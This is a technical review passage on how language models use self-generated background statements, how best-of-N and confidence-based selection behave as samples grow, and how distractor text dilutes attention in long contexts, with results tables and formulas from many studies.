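However, luck alone doesn't necessarily make longer lists worse. If 5% of statements are still useful as the list grows, a list of 100 contains about five useful ones, and any of them could get a lucky score. The highest score among those five averages about 3.2 standard deviations, against 2.5 for the highest among the 95 idle ones. For accuracy to fall, something else has to go wrong. The model may run out of useful things to add, so that nearly all the extra statements are idle, or the errors may favour a wrong answer.

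The kind of error therefore matters more than its size:

- An error that multiplies the probability of every choice by the same factor cancels out when the model rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
- Errors that are equally likely to help any choice blur the ranking, but the right answer keeps its advantage on average.
- Errors that consistently favour one wrong choice can reverse the ranking. In the golf example, "In most games, the player with the most points wins" pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and every further sentence like it gives that answer another chance at the top score.

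In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write many solutions to each of a set of competition mathematics problems and measured its confidence in each solution. Choosing the final answer with the highest average confidence across the solutions that reached it gave 46.9% accuracy with 8 attempts per problem and only 32.9% with 64. Taking the first attempt's answer gave 49.1%. A likely reason for the drop is that averaging evens out chance variation in confidence for an answer that appears forty times but not for one that appears once, so as attempts increase, a rare wrong answer is more likely to have the highest average.

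Robot control has a similar problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidate actions grows, selection increasingly favours actions that were scored too high. Choosing at random among the high-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one helped modestly.

### Producing a right answer and recognising it

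The same difficulty arises on a larger scale when a model samples many full answers to a question, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly there. Each extra sample raises the chance that at least one answer is right, but the ability to pick out that answer often improves more slowly.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, at least one answer was right for 91.9% of questions, while the first answer was right for 68.4% and a majority vote among all 100 for 72.2%. On the hardest test, GPQA Diamond, at least one answer was right for 81.0% of questions, but the majority vote was right for only 47.4%. A method in which the model checked its own answers scored within one point of the first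 answer on all four tests.

The gap between the share of problems with a right answer in the pool and the share where a right answer is selected can also widen with more samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), it grew from 22 percentage points at 8 samples to 31 at 16.

Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, with enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, further samples make it more likely to win, even though they also make it more likely that at least one sample is right. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45% and had stopped improving by about 64 attempts.

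Newer models can do much better when the pool is small and they can check the work. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models that wrote three answers to each of 60 mathematics problems, read all three and chose one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote at least one right answer for 54 of the problems and chose a right one for 52. Across the five models in the study, though, choosing this way was only slightly better than voting, with 186 right answers against 182 on the same 292 pools.

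Recent models also struggle to recognise the right answer when there is nothing to calculate. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tested how well Gemini Flash could predict particular people's opinions. When the model listed several possible stances with a probability for each, the list included the right one in 73.2% of cases. The model ranked it first in only 34.8% of those cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. Another method produced much more similar candidates, which included the right stance in only 33.8% of cases, but the model chose it in 81% of those. Multiplying these rates gives an overall accuracy of about 25% for the varied list and about 27% for the narrow one, so including the right stance twice as often did not improve accuracy.

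Background statements are probably more like the opinion task than the mathematics. A model can redo a calculation to check it, but it often has no independent way to check a remembered fact.

### When confidence is a good guide

The main advantages of picking the most confident answer are practical. It needs no training, no labelled examples and no second model to judge the answers, and the model already computes the probabilities as it generates each answer. It also works for tasks such as writing code, where voting is impossible because no two answers are identical.

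Its accuracy is respectable as well. Kang and colleagues defined a measure called self-certainty:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \, p(j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The measure is zero when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few. On the mathematics problems, taking the single most certain of 64 answers scored 56.7%, compared with 49.1% for taking the first answer and 63.4% for a plain vote. Giving more certain answers more votes scored 64.1%. On another mathematics test, results from the other confidence measures levelled off or declined after 16 samples.

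Voting did better there because right answers tended to be common. When only one statement is useful, it may lead to one right answer among twenty wrong ones. A vote would miss that answer, but taking the highest-scoring one can still find it. In the geometry study, when a pool contained only one right answer, taking the top-scoring candidate found it 14.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a weighted vote. With three or more right answers in the pool, the vote was better. Liu and colleagues saw a similar but smaller difference on QASC. Taking the most confident run scored 58.3%, adding the probabilities from all the runs scored 56.3%, and multiplying them scored 55.9%. The score without the statements was 48.2%, so most of the gain came from having them, and only a little from the method of choosing among them.

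Picking the most confident answer can find the useful statement only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right, a property called calibration. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, Liu and colleagues did not use models without further training because those models were poorly calibrated on it. Even the trained model was almost certain of its wrong answer about golf.

The statements also have to be mostly relevant, at least for a model whose answers are easily swayed. As a control, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write random sentences without seeing the question. Adding these lowered T5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 39.9% to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five choices. The rule could select the run with no statement, but T5 was evidently often more confident in runs with an irrelevant sentence. UnifiedQA, which had been trained on this kind of question, scored 85.2%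 without the sentences and 85.4% with them. T5 was also unharmed on QASC, so the risk depends on the questions as well as the model.

Confidence may also be a poor measure of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had three models write ten answers to each question on five tests, and selected one by confidence. They then recomputed confidence with each reasoning step cut off from the earlier ones, so that the score could not reflect whether one step followed from another. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. These figures understate the effect, because selection makes no difference when all ten answers are right or all are wrong. Still, much of the score seems to measure how smoothly each sentence reads, so a false but fluent generated statement could raise confidence nearly as much as a true one.

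An outside check avoids this weakness where one is available. Yang and colleagues also tried programming problems that came with a few worked examples. When they ran the three candidate programs on those examples and kept the one that passed the most examples, they got 453 correct solutions out of 500. They got 376 when the model chose, or 437 if the system kept the first program whenever the model failed to name one.

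## Do stronger models gain less from their own statements?

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Benefit from Knowledge Introspection in Commonsense Reasoning*, compared five models of different strengths. After writing background statements, the weaker models answered more questions correctly and the strongest answered fewer correctly. They call this an introspection paradox and conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable to bad statements. The results don't establish that conclusion, because a model that is usually right has few mistakes to correct, so its score could fall even if bad statements misled it no more often than they misled weaker models.

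### Five models on eight tests

The models were three versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion. The tests were CommonsenseQA, CommonsenseQA 2.0, PIQA, QASC, WinoGrande and three sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA). Each model answered every question directly, and again after writing statements by generated knowledge prompting.

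Liu and colleagues had used that method with a rule that could fall back on the answer the model gave without any statement. Zhao and colleagues instead put the statements into the prompt and used whatever answer the model gave. Their prompt also told the model to choose an answer "based on the given explanations", so a model that followed instructions well might rely on a bad statement.

They tried several other kinds of text in the same way. Two kinds came from other models, Rainier and Crystal. Crystal's makers had trained it both to write statements and to answer questions using them. The first row of the table gives average accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

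| Text written before the answer | 7B (Llama 2) | 13B (Llama 2) | 70B (Llama 2) | 8B (Llama 3) | 70B (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 63.9 | 71.2 | 75.6 | 86.1 |
| Generated knowledge | +3.5 | +3.5 | +1.8 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Self-talk | −3.6 | −0.7 | −7.8 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Rainier's statements | +0.5 | +0.3 | −4.8 | −3.8 | −6.3 |
| Crystal-11B's statements | +3.1 | +3.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
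| Step-by-step reasoning | −3.2 | −2.9 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

With generated knowledge, the benefit shrinks as the models get stronger. Self-talk shows no such trend, as it lowered the average of every model, and Llama-2-70b lost almost four times as much as the stronger Llama-3-70B. Step-by-step reasoning shows the reverse trend, with losses only for the two weakest models. The cause of the paradox, whatever it is, therefore doesn't apply to all self-generated text.

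The rows for Rainier and Crystal suggest that the knowledge of the model writing the statements matters, as well as that of the model reading them. Llama-3-70B lost 6.3 points with Rainier's statements, 3.0 with those of the larger Crystal, and 2.4 with its own. A small model's statements rarely contain anything new to a large model, but they can still be false.

The results also varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. Llama-3-70B, the strongest model, lost 7.4 points on OpenBookQA, 7.3 on QASC and 5.2 on ARC-Easy, three tests on which it had answered between 90% and 98% of questions correctly without help. On WinoGrande, the hardest test, it started at 69.5% and gained 8.4 points, more than any other model. Llama-2-7b started at 50.8% on WinoGrande's two-way choices and gained only 1.3 points.

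### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

The claim about vulnerability rests on two measures:

$$\text{gain rate} = P(\text{wrong before, right after} \mid \text{useful statement}),$$

$$\text{risk rate} = P(\text{right before, wrong after} \mid \text{harmful statement}).$$

"Before" refers to the direct answer and "after" to the answer given with the statement. Stronger models generally had lower gain rates and higher risk rates.

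Both rates, however, depend on how often the model was already right. Suppose a harmful statement has a 15% chance of spoiling a right answer from any model. A model that is right 54% of the time then has a risk rate of 8%, and one that is right 86% of the time has a risk rate of 13%. The second model looks more vulnerable only because it has more right answers to lose. The gain rate has the opposite bias. If a useful statement corrects 30% of mistakes, the gain rate is 14% for the first model and 4% for the second.

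A fairer measure of vulnerability would count only the questions that the model first answered correctly:

$$P(\text{wrong after} \mid \text{right before, harmful statement}) = \frac{\text{risk rate}}{P(\text{right before} \mid \text{harmful statement})}.$$

The matching measure of benefit would count only the questions a model first got wrong. These measures would still not be perfectly fair, because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions. Giving every model the same statements on the same questions would also deal with that problem.

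The same reasoning applies to overall accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, worked out the relationship for models that answer a question, see their answer and then answer again. If $A$ is the accuracy before, $r$ the share of wrong answers that become right, and $l$ the share of right answers that become wrong, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - A)\,r - A\,l.$$

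Suppose that all five Llama models had the same rates, with statements correcting 13.6% of wrong answers and spoiling 5% of right ones. The changes would be +3.5, +1.7, +0.4, −0.5 and −2.4 points, against measured changes of +3.5, +3.5, +1.8, −0.1 and −2.4. The first and last match because the two rates come from solving the equation for those models. The other three are only roughly right, and other combinations of rates could fit as well. But the change from gain to loss can occur even if all the models are equally vulnerable.

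Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that answering a set of school mathematics problems again raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.0% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly less likely to abandon a right answer (3.2% against 4.4%). It lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct and corrected a smaller share of them than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Experiments with misleading text from outside the model give mixed evidence on whether stronger models are less vulnerable to it. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong choice as the answer. They divided each model's loss in accuracy by its original accuracy, so a drop of five percentage points counted as a 6.25% loss for a model that started at 80% and an 8.33% loss for one that started at 60%. In all four model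 families they tested, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, got a different result with a series of worked examples that all followed the same false rule. They measured how often models gave the true answer rather than the one the rule implied. Among Qwen3 models, this share fell slightly with size, from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Larger models are better at working out a rule from examples, which may make them more likely to apply a false one. Recent leading models can still be misled: GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. A background statement is more like Samsami and colleagues' hint than a series of examples, but the models did not write the misleading text themselves in either experiment.

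### What counted as useful or harmful

The gain and risk rates also depend on an unusual definition of useful and harmful statements. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each statement from 0 to 2 on truth and on relevance. Zhao and colleagues labelled a statement harmful only if both scores were below 2, and useful otherwise. A true statement therefore counts as useful even if it is irrelevant or misleading. In the golf example, "Most golf courses have eighteen holes" and "In most games, the player with the most points wins" would both count as useful.

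Under this definition, the risk rate leaves out cases where a true statement led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Such cases may be common. *Focus on Your Question!* (2024) examined commonsense questions that models answered correctly when they answered directly but incorrectly after reasoning step by step. In about 67% of these cases, the reasoning was factually correct, but either it did not fit the question or the final answer did not fit the reasoning.

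A third measure, information gain, concerns certainty rather than correctness:

$$IG = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, K).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers $A$. The first term is conditioned on the question $Q$, and the second on both $Q$ and the statement $K$. For two choices, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. A statement that moves the model from 50–50 to 90–10 has an information gain of about 0.53 bits, and one that moves it the other way has a gain of about −0.53 bits.

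Statements tended to make the weaker Llama models more certain and the stronger ones less certain, especially when the statements were harmful. Zhao and colleagues think this is because statements often give a strong model conflicting signals. That is plausible, but a model that is already nearly certain has little room to become more so. Becoming less certain after reading a false statement is also better than becoming certain of a wrong answer. Information gain can also miss a change in which answer the model favors. In the golf example, the useful sentence moved the model from near-certainty in the wrong answer to near-certainty in the right one, but the information gain was about zero.

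### Attention to a few words of the question

To find out where harmful statements come from, the researchers traced how strongly each word of a question influenced each word of the statement. They used a method that increases a model's attention weights from zero to their actual values and adds up how much the output responds along the way. For a matrix of attention weights $A$ and an output $F$, the score is

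$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A connection gets a high score if its attention weight is large and changing it would change the output.

When a model wrote a harmful statement, the question had more total influence, especially in the middle layers of the network, and that influence was more concentrated on a few pairs of words. For example, one question asked what certain friends were if a man's fear of illness kept him from visiting them. Llama-2-7b wrote the harmful statement "The man had a fear of hospitals", and the influence scores were very high for particular words of the question. The scores were more even for a useful statement about reading and vocabulary.

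Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model gives too much weight to a local cue and too little to the rest of the question. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. A question with one striking word might both concentrate attention and be hard to write a good statement for, in which case the concentration wouldn't be what makes the statement bad. The total influence is also a sum over all pairs of words, so longer statements can score higher because they contain more pairs. The measure of concentration adjusts for length, but Zhao and colleagues took it from the layer where the total influence of useful and harmful statements differed most, which may exaggerate the difference in concentration.

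A better test of cause is to change the attention and see whether the statements improve, which their remedy does in part.

### Discarding and rewriting statements

The remedy has two stages and needs no further training of the model. The first stage discards doubtful statements using two signals:

- **Entropy.** If the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens while writing a statement, it was unsure what to write. The method treats a high average entropy as a sign that the statement may be false.
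- **Similarity.** The method averages the model's internal representations of the words in the statement, does the same for the question, and measures the angle between the two averages. A low similarity suggests that the statement is irrelevant.

The threshold depends on the model's strength and the task's difficulty. Strength is measured by how well the model predicts answers on a general knowledge test, and difficulty by the model's average uncertainty about its answers. The threshold is meant to make a strong model rely mostly on direct answers on an easy task, and to let a weak model keep more of its statements on a hard one.

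In the second stage, the model writes a replacement for each discarded statement with its attention spread more evenly. Normally, a model turns raw attention scores $S$ into weights with the softmax function. Here it first divides them by a temperature:

$$\tau = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}}\right), \qquad \text{weights} = \text{softmax}(S/\tau).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the original weights, $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy, and $\alpha$ is 1.7. Perfectly even attention doesn't change. If two words had weights of 98% and 2%, the temperature would be about 2.5 and the new weights would be about 83% and 17%. The replacement must then pass the same checks as the original.

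DeepSeek-V3 scored the replacements for harmful statements much higher than the originals. Average truth rose from 0.31 to 1.38 out of 2, and relevance from 0.63 to 1.24. But statements chosen for their low scores would probably improve on a second attempt even with ordinary attention. Rewritten useful statements got slightly worse, as one would also expect from chance, with truth falling from 1.70 to 1.61 and relevance from 1.84 to 1.50. A comparison with second attempts made with ordinary attention would show how much the smoothing contributed.

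The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the eight tests.

| Method | 7B (Llama 2) | 13B (Llama 2) | 70B (Llama 2) | 8B (Llama 3) | 70B (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.4 | 63.9 | 71.2 | 75.6 | 86.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 51.2 | 61.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 86.6 |
| All generated statements | 57.9 | 67.4 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 83.7 |
| Discarding only | 56.5 | 67.3 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
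| Discarding and rewriting | 56.8 | 67.9 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 86.6 |

The full remedy beat direct answers with every model. With Llama-3-70B, it scored 2.9 points higher than using all the statements, but answering directly, without statements, already scored 2.4 points higher. The remedy therefore beat direct answers by only half a point, the same gain as step-by-step reasoning. With Llama-2-7b, the remedy scored lower than using all the statements, so it must have removed some that helped.

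The filter also removed most of the benefit on WinoGrande, where Llama-3-70B scored 77.9% with all its statements and 71.9% with the filter. Using every statement helped this model on only two of the eight tests, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA 2.0. Using them all on those two tests and none on the other six would have given an average of just over 87%. That choice relies on hindsight, but it shows that the filter missed much of the available gain.

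### Evidence from newer models

The Llama models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Leading models now score so highly on most of the older commonsense tests that background statements could hardly raise their accuracy, though they could still lower it. Testing whether statements still help requires harder questions.

*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) reports that generated statements still helped two small models. In one method, the model writes down what it remembers about a question before answering. The models also saw up to ten retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer. On three tests that require combining several facts, average accuracy rose from 24.4% to 28.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.4% to 30.9% for the newer Qwen3-8B. On four other tests of factual knowledge, it rose from 27.6% to 38.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and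 from 28.9% to 37.2% for Qwen3-8B. Both models had many wrong answers to correct, so these gains are consistent with the results for the weaker Llama models.

Most recent evidence on the strongest models concerns reasoning rather than separate background statements. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 questions that are easy for people, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. Reasoning raised accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. It lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics questions by 26.7 points, but there were only five of them.

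Studies that compare weaker and stronger models disagree about who benefits more:

- In programming, *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) found that the advantage of reasoning fell from 8.57% to 2.13% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.
- In driving decisions, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compared versions of one model at different stages of training. Reasoning helped the weakest version and harmed the stronger ones. When the researchers reversed directions at random in the reasoning of a stronger version, its navigation score fell from 72.1 to 16.8, so it was still relying heavily on the text.
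- In text classification, *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found larger and steadier gains for large models. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Kimi-K2 both scored about 80% without reasoning. Long reasoning added 0.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Kimi-K2.
- On clinical text, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models and found that reasoning lowered scores by 5.8% in the strongest fifth and 9.9% in the weakest.

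The text classification result is especially informative because the stronger model gained far more even though both models started with almost the same accuracy and so had about the same room to improve. The clinical result is also the opposite of what we would expect if strength made models more vulnerable to their own text.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without reasoning on factual questions and found changes ranging from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. It attributes the losses largely to models declining to answer more often, so not all losses come from misleading text.

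*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the fairer measure of benefit, because it looks separately at facts that a model has stored but cannot reliably recall without reasoning. In reasoning models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of these facts. Strong models can therefore still gain a lot from their own text on questions they would otherwise get wrong.

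## How do extra statements weaken a model's attention to the relevant one?

Each extra generated statement in the context takes some of the model's attention away from the useful one. How much it takes depends mainly on how closely it matches what the question asks for. A few plausible distractors can take as much attention as thousands of words of unrelated text. A longer context may also hurt performance by itself, especially on reasoning, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looked in 2025.

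### From scores to weights

A model reads its context through attention heads, small units that each compute their own set of weights. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 of them. Before the model writes a token, each head compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier token, and gives every token a score. The better the two lists match, the higher the score. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into weights that add up to one:

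$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A lead of one point in score multiplies the weight by about 2.7, and a lead of eight points multiplies it by about 3,000.

Suppose that one relevant item outscores each of $N$ other items by a margin $d$. If the others score $s$, the relevant item scores $s + d$, and its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{s+d}}{e^{s+d} + N e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-d}}.$$

If the relevant item's attention score is 8 higher than that of each idle item, it receives 75% of the attention weight when there are 1,000 idle items and 23% when there are 10,000. Ten close competitors, each scoring 1 below the relevant item, reduce its weight to 21% even with no idle items present. Each competitor takes as much weight as about 1,100 idle items.

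The next table starts with 1,000 idle items at a margin of 8 and adds close competitors at a margin of 1.

| Close competitors | Weight on the relevant item |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 12% |

The first competing statement lowers the relevant text's attention weight by 16 percentage points, while going from ten competitors to twenty lowers it by only 8, so dilution is steepest at the start. However, a model may still answer correctly after the relevant text has lost much of its weight.

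### The first few distractors

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested whether accuracy falls in the same way. They gave models a question, one passage containing the answer, and enough distractor passages to fill a context of fixed length. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the same topic, screened with another model to remove any that contained the answer. The easy distractors repeated a few filler sentences about green grass and blue sky. They varied the mix of hard and easy distractors without changing the length, which separated the effect of competition from the effect of length.

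The table gives accuracy in per cent at 128,000 tokens, on four sets of factual questions.

| Model and questions | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | All hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 81.0 | 63.0 | 41.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 90.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, PopQA | 98.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 80.0 |

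About ten passages, only 1% of this context, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 18 points. In the first three rows, more than half of the total loss came with the first 10% of hard distractors. In the last row, that first 10% accounted for only 4 of the 18 points lost. Each figure is based on 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues also measured attention scores inside Llama-3.1-8B, using the small group of heads that attended most to the answer passage. Scores for that passage were about 7 to 10 points higher than for the filler, but only 2 to 3 points higher than for the hard distractors. On average, a token in a hard distractor received as much attention weight as about 340 tokens of filler.

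### How large a lead does the relevant text need?

Rearranging the formula for the weight gives the margin needed to keep it at a chosen level:

$$d = \ln N + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For the relevant item to keep 75% of the attention weight, its score must exceed those of the idle items by 8.0 when there are 1,000 of them and by 10.3 when there are 10,000. This assumes that the idle items all have the same score. In practice their scores vary, and adding more items makes it more likely that one will score highly by chance.

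Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, proved a theorem about this. They assumed that:

- the score of the relevant item never exceeds a ceiling $\gamma$;
- the scores of the $N$ distractors are independent draws from one normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$;
- when the weight on the relevant item falls below a threshold $\rho$, the model is right no more often than a base rate $a_0$, such as the rate from guessing.

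Accuracy then has an upper limit:

$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N, \qquad b = \gamma + \tau \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal draw falls less than $x$ standard deviations above the mean, and $\tau$ is the softmax temperature, which divides the scores and is normally 1. The proof works because a single distractor scoring above $b$ pushes the relevant item below the threshold. The probability that no distractor scores above $b$ is $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

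For example, suppose the threshold is one half, so that $b$ equals $\gamma$, and the base rate is zero. If the ceiling is three standard deviations, accuracy can be at most 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000, and practically zero with 10,000. For high accuracy to remain possible, the ceiling must grow roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors and 4.3 for 10,000. Even that may not be enough, because the proof leaves out the combined weight of all but the strongest distractor.

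Ghaffari and colleagues tested their assumptions on two small models, and the assumptions did not hold exactly. In Gemma-3-4B, attention to the distractor sentences did not follow a normal distribution at any length tested, and with 100 sentences the values were not independent in either model. The predicted growth rate was still a fair guide. In Llama-3-8B, the highest value was on average 93% to 97% of what $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ predicts. In Gemma-3-4B, the highest value was close to the prediction with 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% above it with 50 sentences. The theorem gives a good reason to expect a fixed lead to fail eventually, but it can't predict when that will happen in a particular model. It also counts only distractors strong enough to compete, and their number can't be determined by reading the text.

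### When nothing marks the right statement

Some of the largest drops in accuracy occur when distractors contradict the relevant statement. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence giving a secret code among other sentences and asked Gemma-3-4B for the code. With up to 400 sentences of generic filler, the model always answered correctly. They then fixed the number of distractors at 50 and made some of them decoys, which had the same wording as the true sentence but a different code. Accuracy was 100% with no decoys, 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five, with 15 trials per condition.

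However, nothing in the text identified the true code. A model that guessed among the codes would be right 50% of the time with one decoy, 33% with two and 17% with five. With so few trials, the results are consistent with guessing, so they are poor evidence that the decoys weakened the model's attention to the true code.

Similar distractors did less damage when the question did have a clear answer. In another experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and asked about one fictional character. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were always right when the other records were unrelated. When every record followed the same template but concerned a different character, Claude scored 88.9% and GPT-4.1 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and more than a third of the calls to Claude had failed, which may have skewed its result.

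Liu (2026) compares the effects of competition and length directly in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words, or competing sentences of the same form, with nouns drawn from a list of 51. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 100% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, it scored 11% to 21%.

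Because the nouns came from a short list, some of the competing sentences gave a different code for the river. These conflicting sentences caused nearly all of the drop in scores. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when there was no conflicting sentence and 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Sentences that had the same form but named another noun lowered scores very little. Liu could not test their effect alone in longer contexts, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflicting sentence.

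A rival also makes Liu's question ambiguous, but ambiguity doesn't explain the whole loss. If a model split its probability evenly between two codes, the right one would keep half its original probability. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one rival cut it to about a quarter on average.

Liu also recorded how much attention the model gave the true sentence in each of 126,473 trials. Depending on the model, attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Among the trials without rivals, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so it predicted the loss mostly because it differed between contexts with rivals and contexts without them.

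Generated statements can contradict one another in the same way, and nothing marks which is true. But a model may know enough about golf or penguins to reject a false statement about them, whereas it has no prior knowledge of an invented code. Results with invented codes could therefore overstate the harm from contradictions about familiar facts.

### Finding one document among thousands

Dilution is clearer in very large collections of documents. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a whole collection and write the code number of the document that answers a question. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). For comparison, they trained a conventional retriever from the same starting model. This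 retriever scores each document separately, so the documents cannot dilute one another.

The first four rows of the table give the percentage of questions for which each system put the right document first. The last row gives the share of one layer's attention output that came from the right document.

| Number of documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch, MS MARCO | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
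| Conventional retriever, MS MARCO | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| BlockSearch, HotpotQA | 97.0 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Conventional retriever, HotpotQA | 99.0 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| Share of attention output, MS MARCO | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The total size of the layer's output fell by only 36%, so material from other documents had largely replaced that from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the right document the highest score for 33% of questions, but BlockSearch identified it for only 18.8%.

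Dilution can't be the only cause, because the larger collections also had more close competitors. The full set included 24 for each question, while the 500-document version had about one for every four questions. This explains why the conventional retriever also got worse. On MS MARCO, which uses real search queries, the retriever lost 75 points, so most of BlockSearch's loss there probably came from the added competitors. On HotpotQA, the retriever lost only about 20 points while BlockSearch lost nearly all of its accuracy, which is much stronger evidence for dilution. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was not trained for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO. That is close to the retriever's result, so it may be only weak evidence for dilution.

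### Repairs to attention

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three changes to how BlockSearch computes attention. The least successful added a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head output less when nothing scores highly. With 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy on MS MARCO only from 0.2% to 2.5%, because the constant can reduce the output without giving the right document a larger share than the others.

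A method called scalable softmax multiplies every score by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a number that the model learns. The margin then grows with the size of the collection, and the weight on the relevant item becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-s d \ln N}} = \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - sd}}.$$

If $sd$ is greater than one, the weight rises with $N$ instead of falling. This brought accuracy with 10,000 documents to about 17% on MS MARCO and 57% on HotpotQA. The right document still received only about 2% of the attention in the layer examined.

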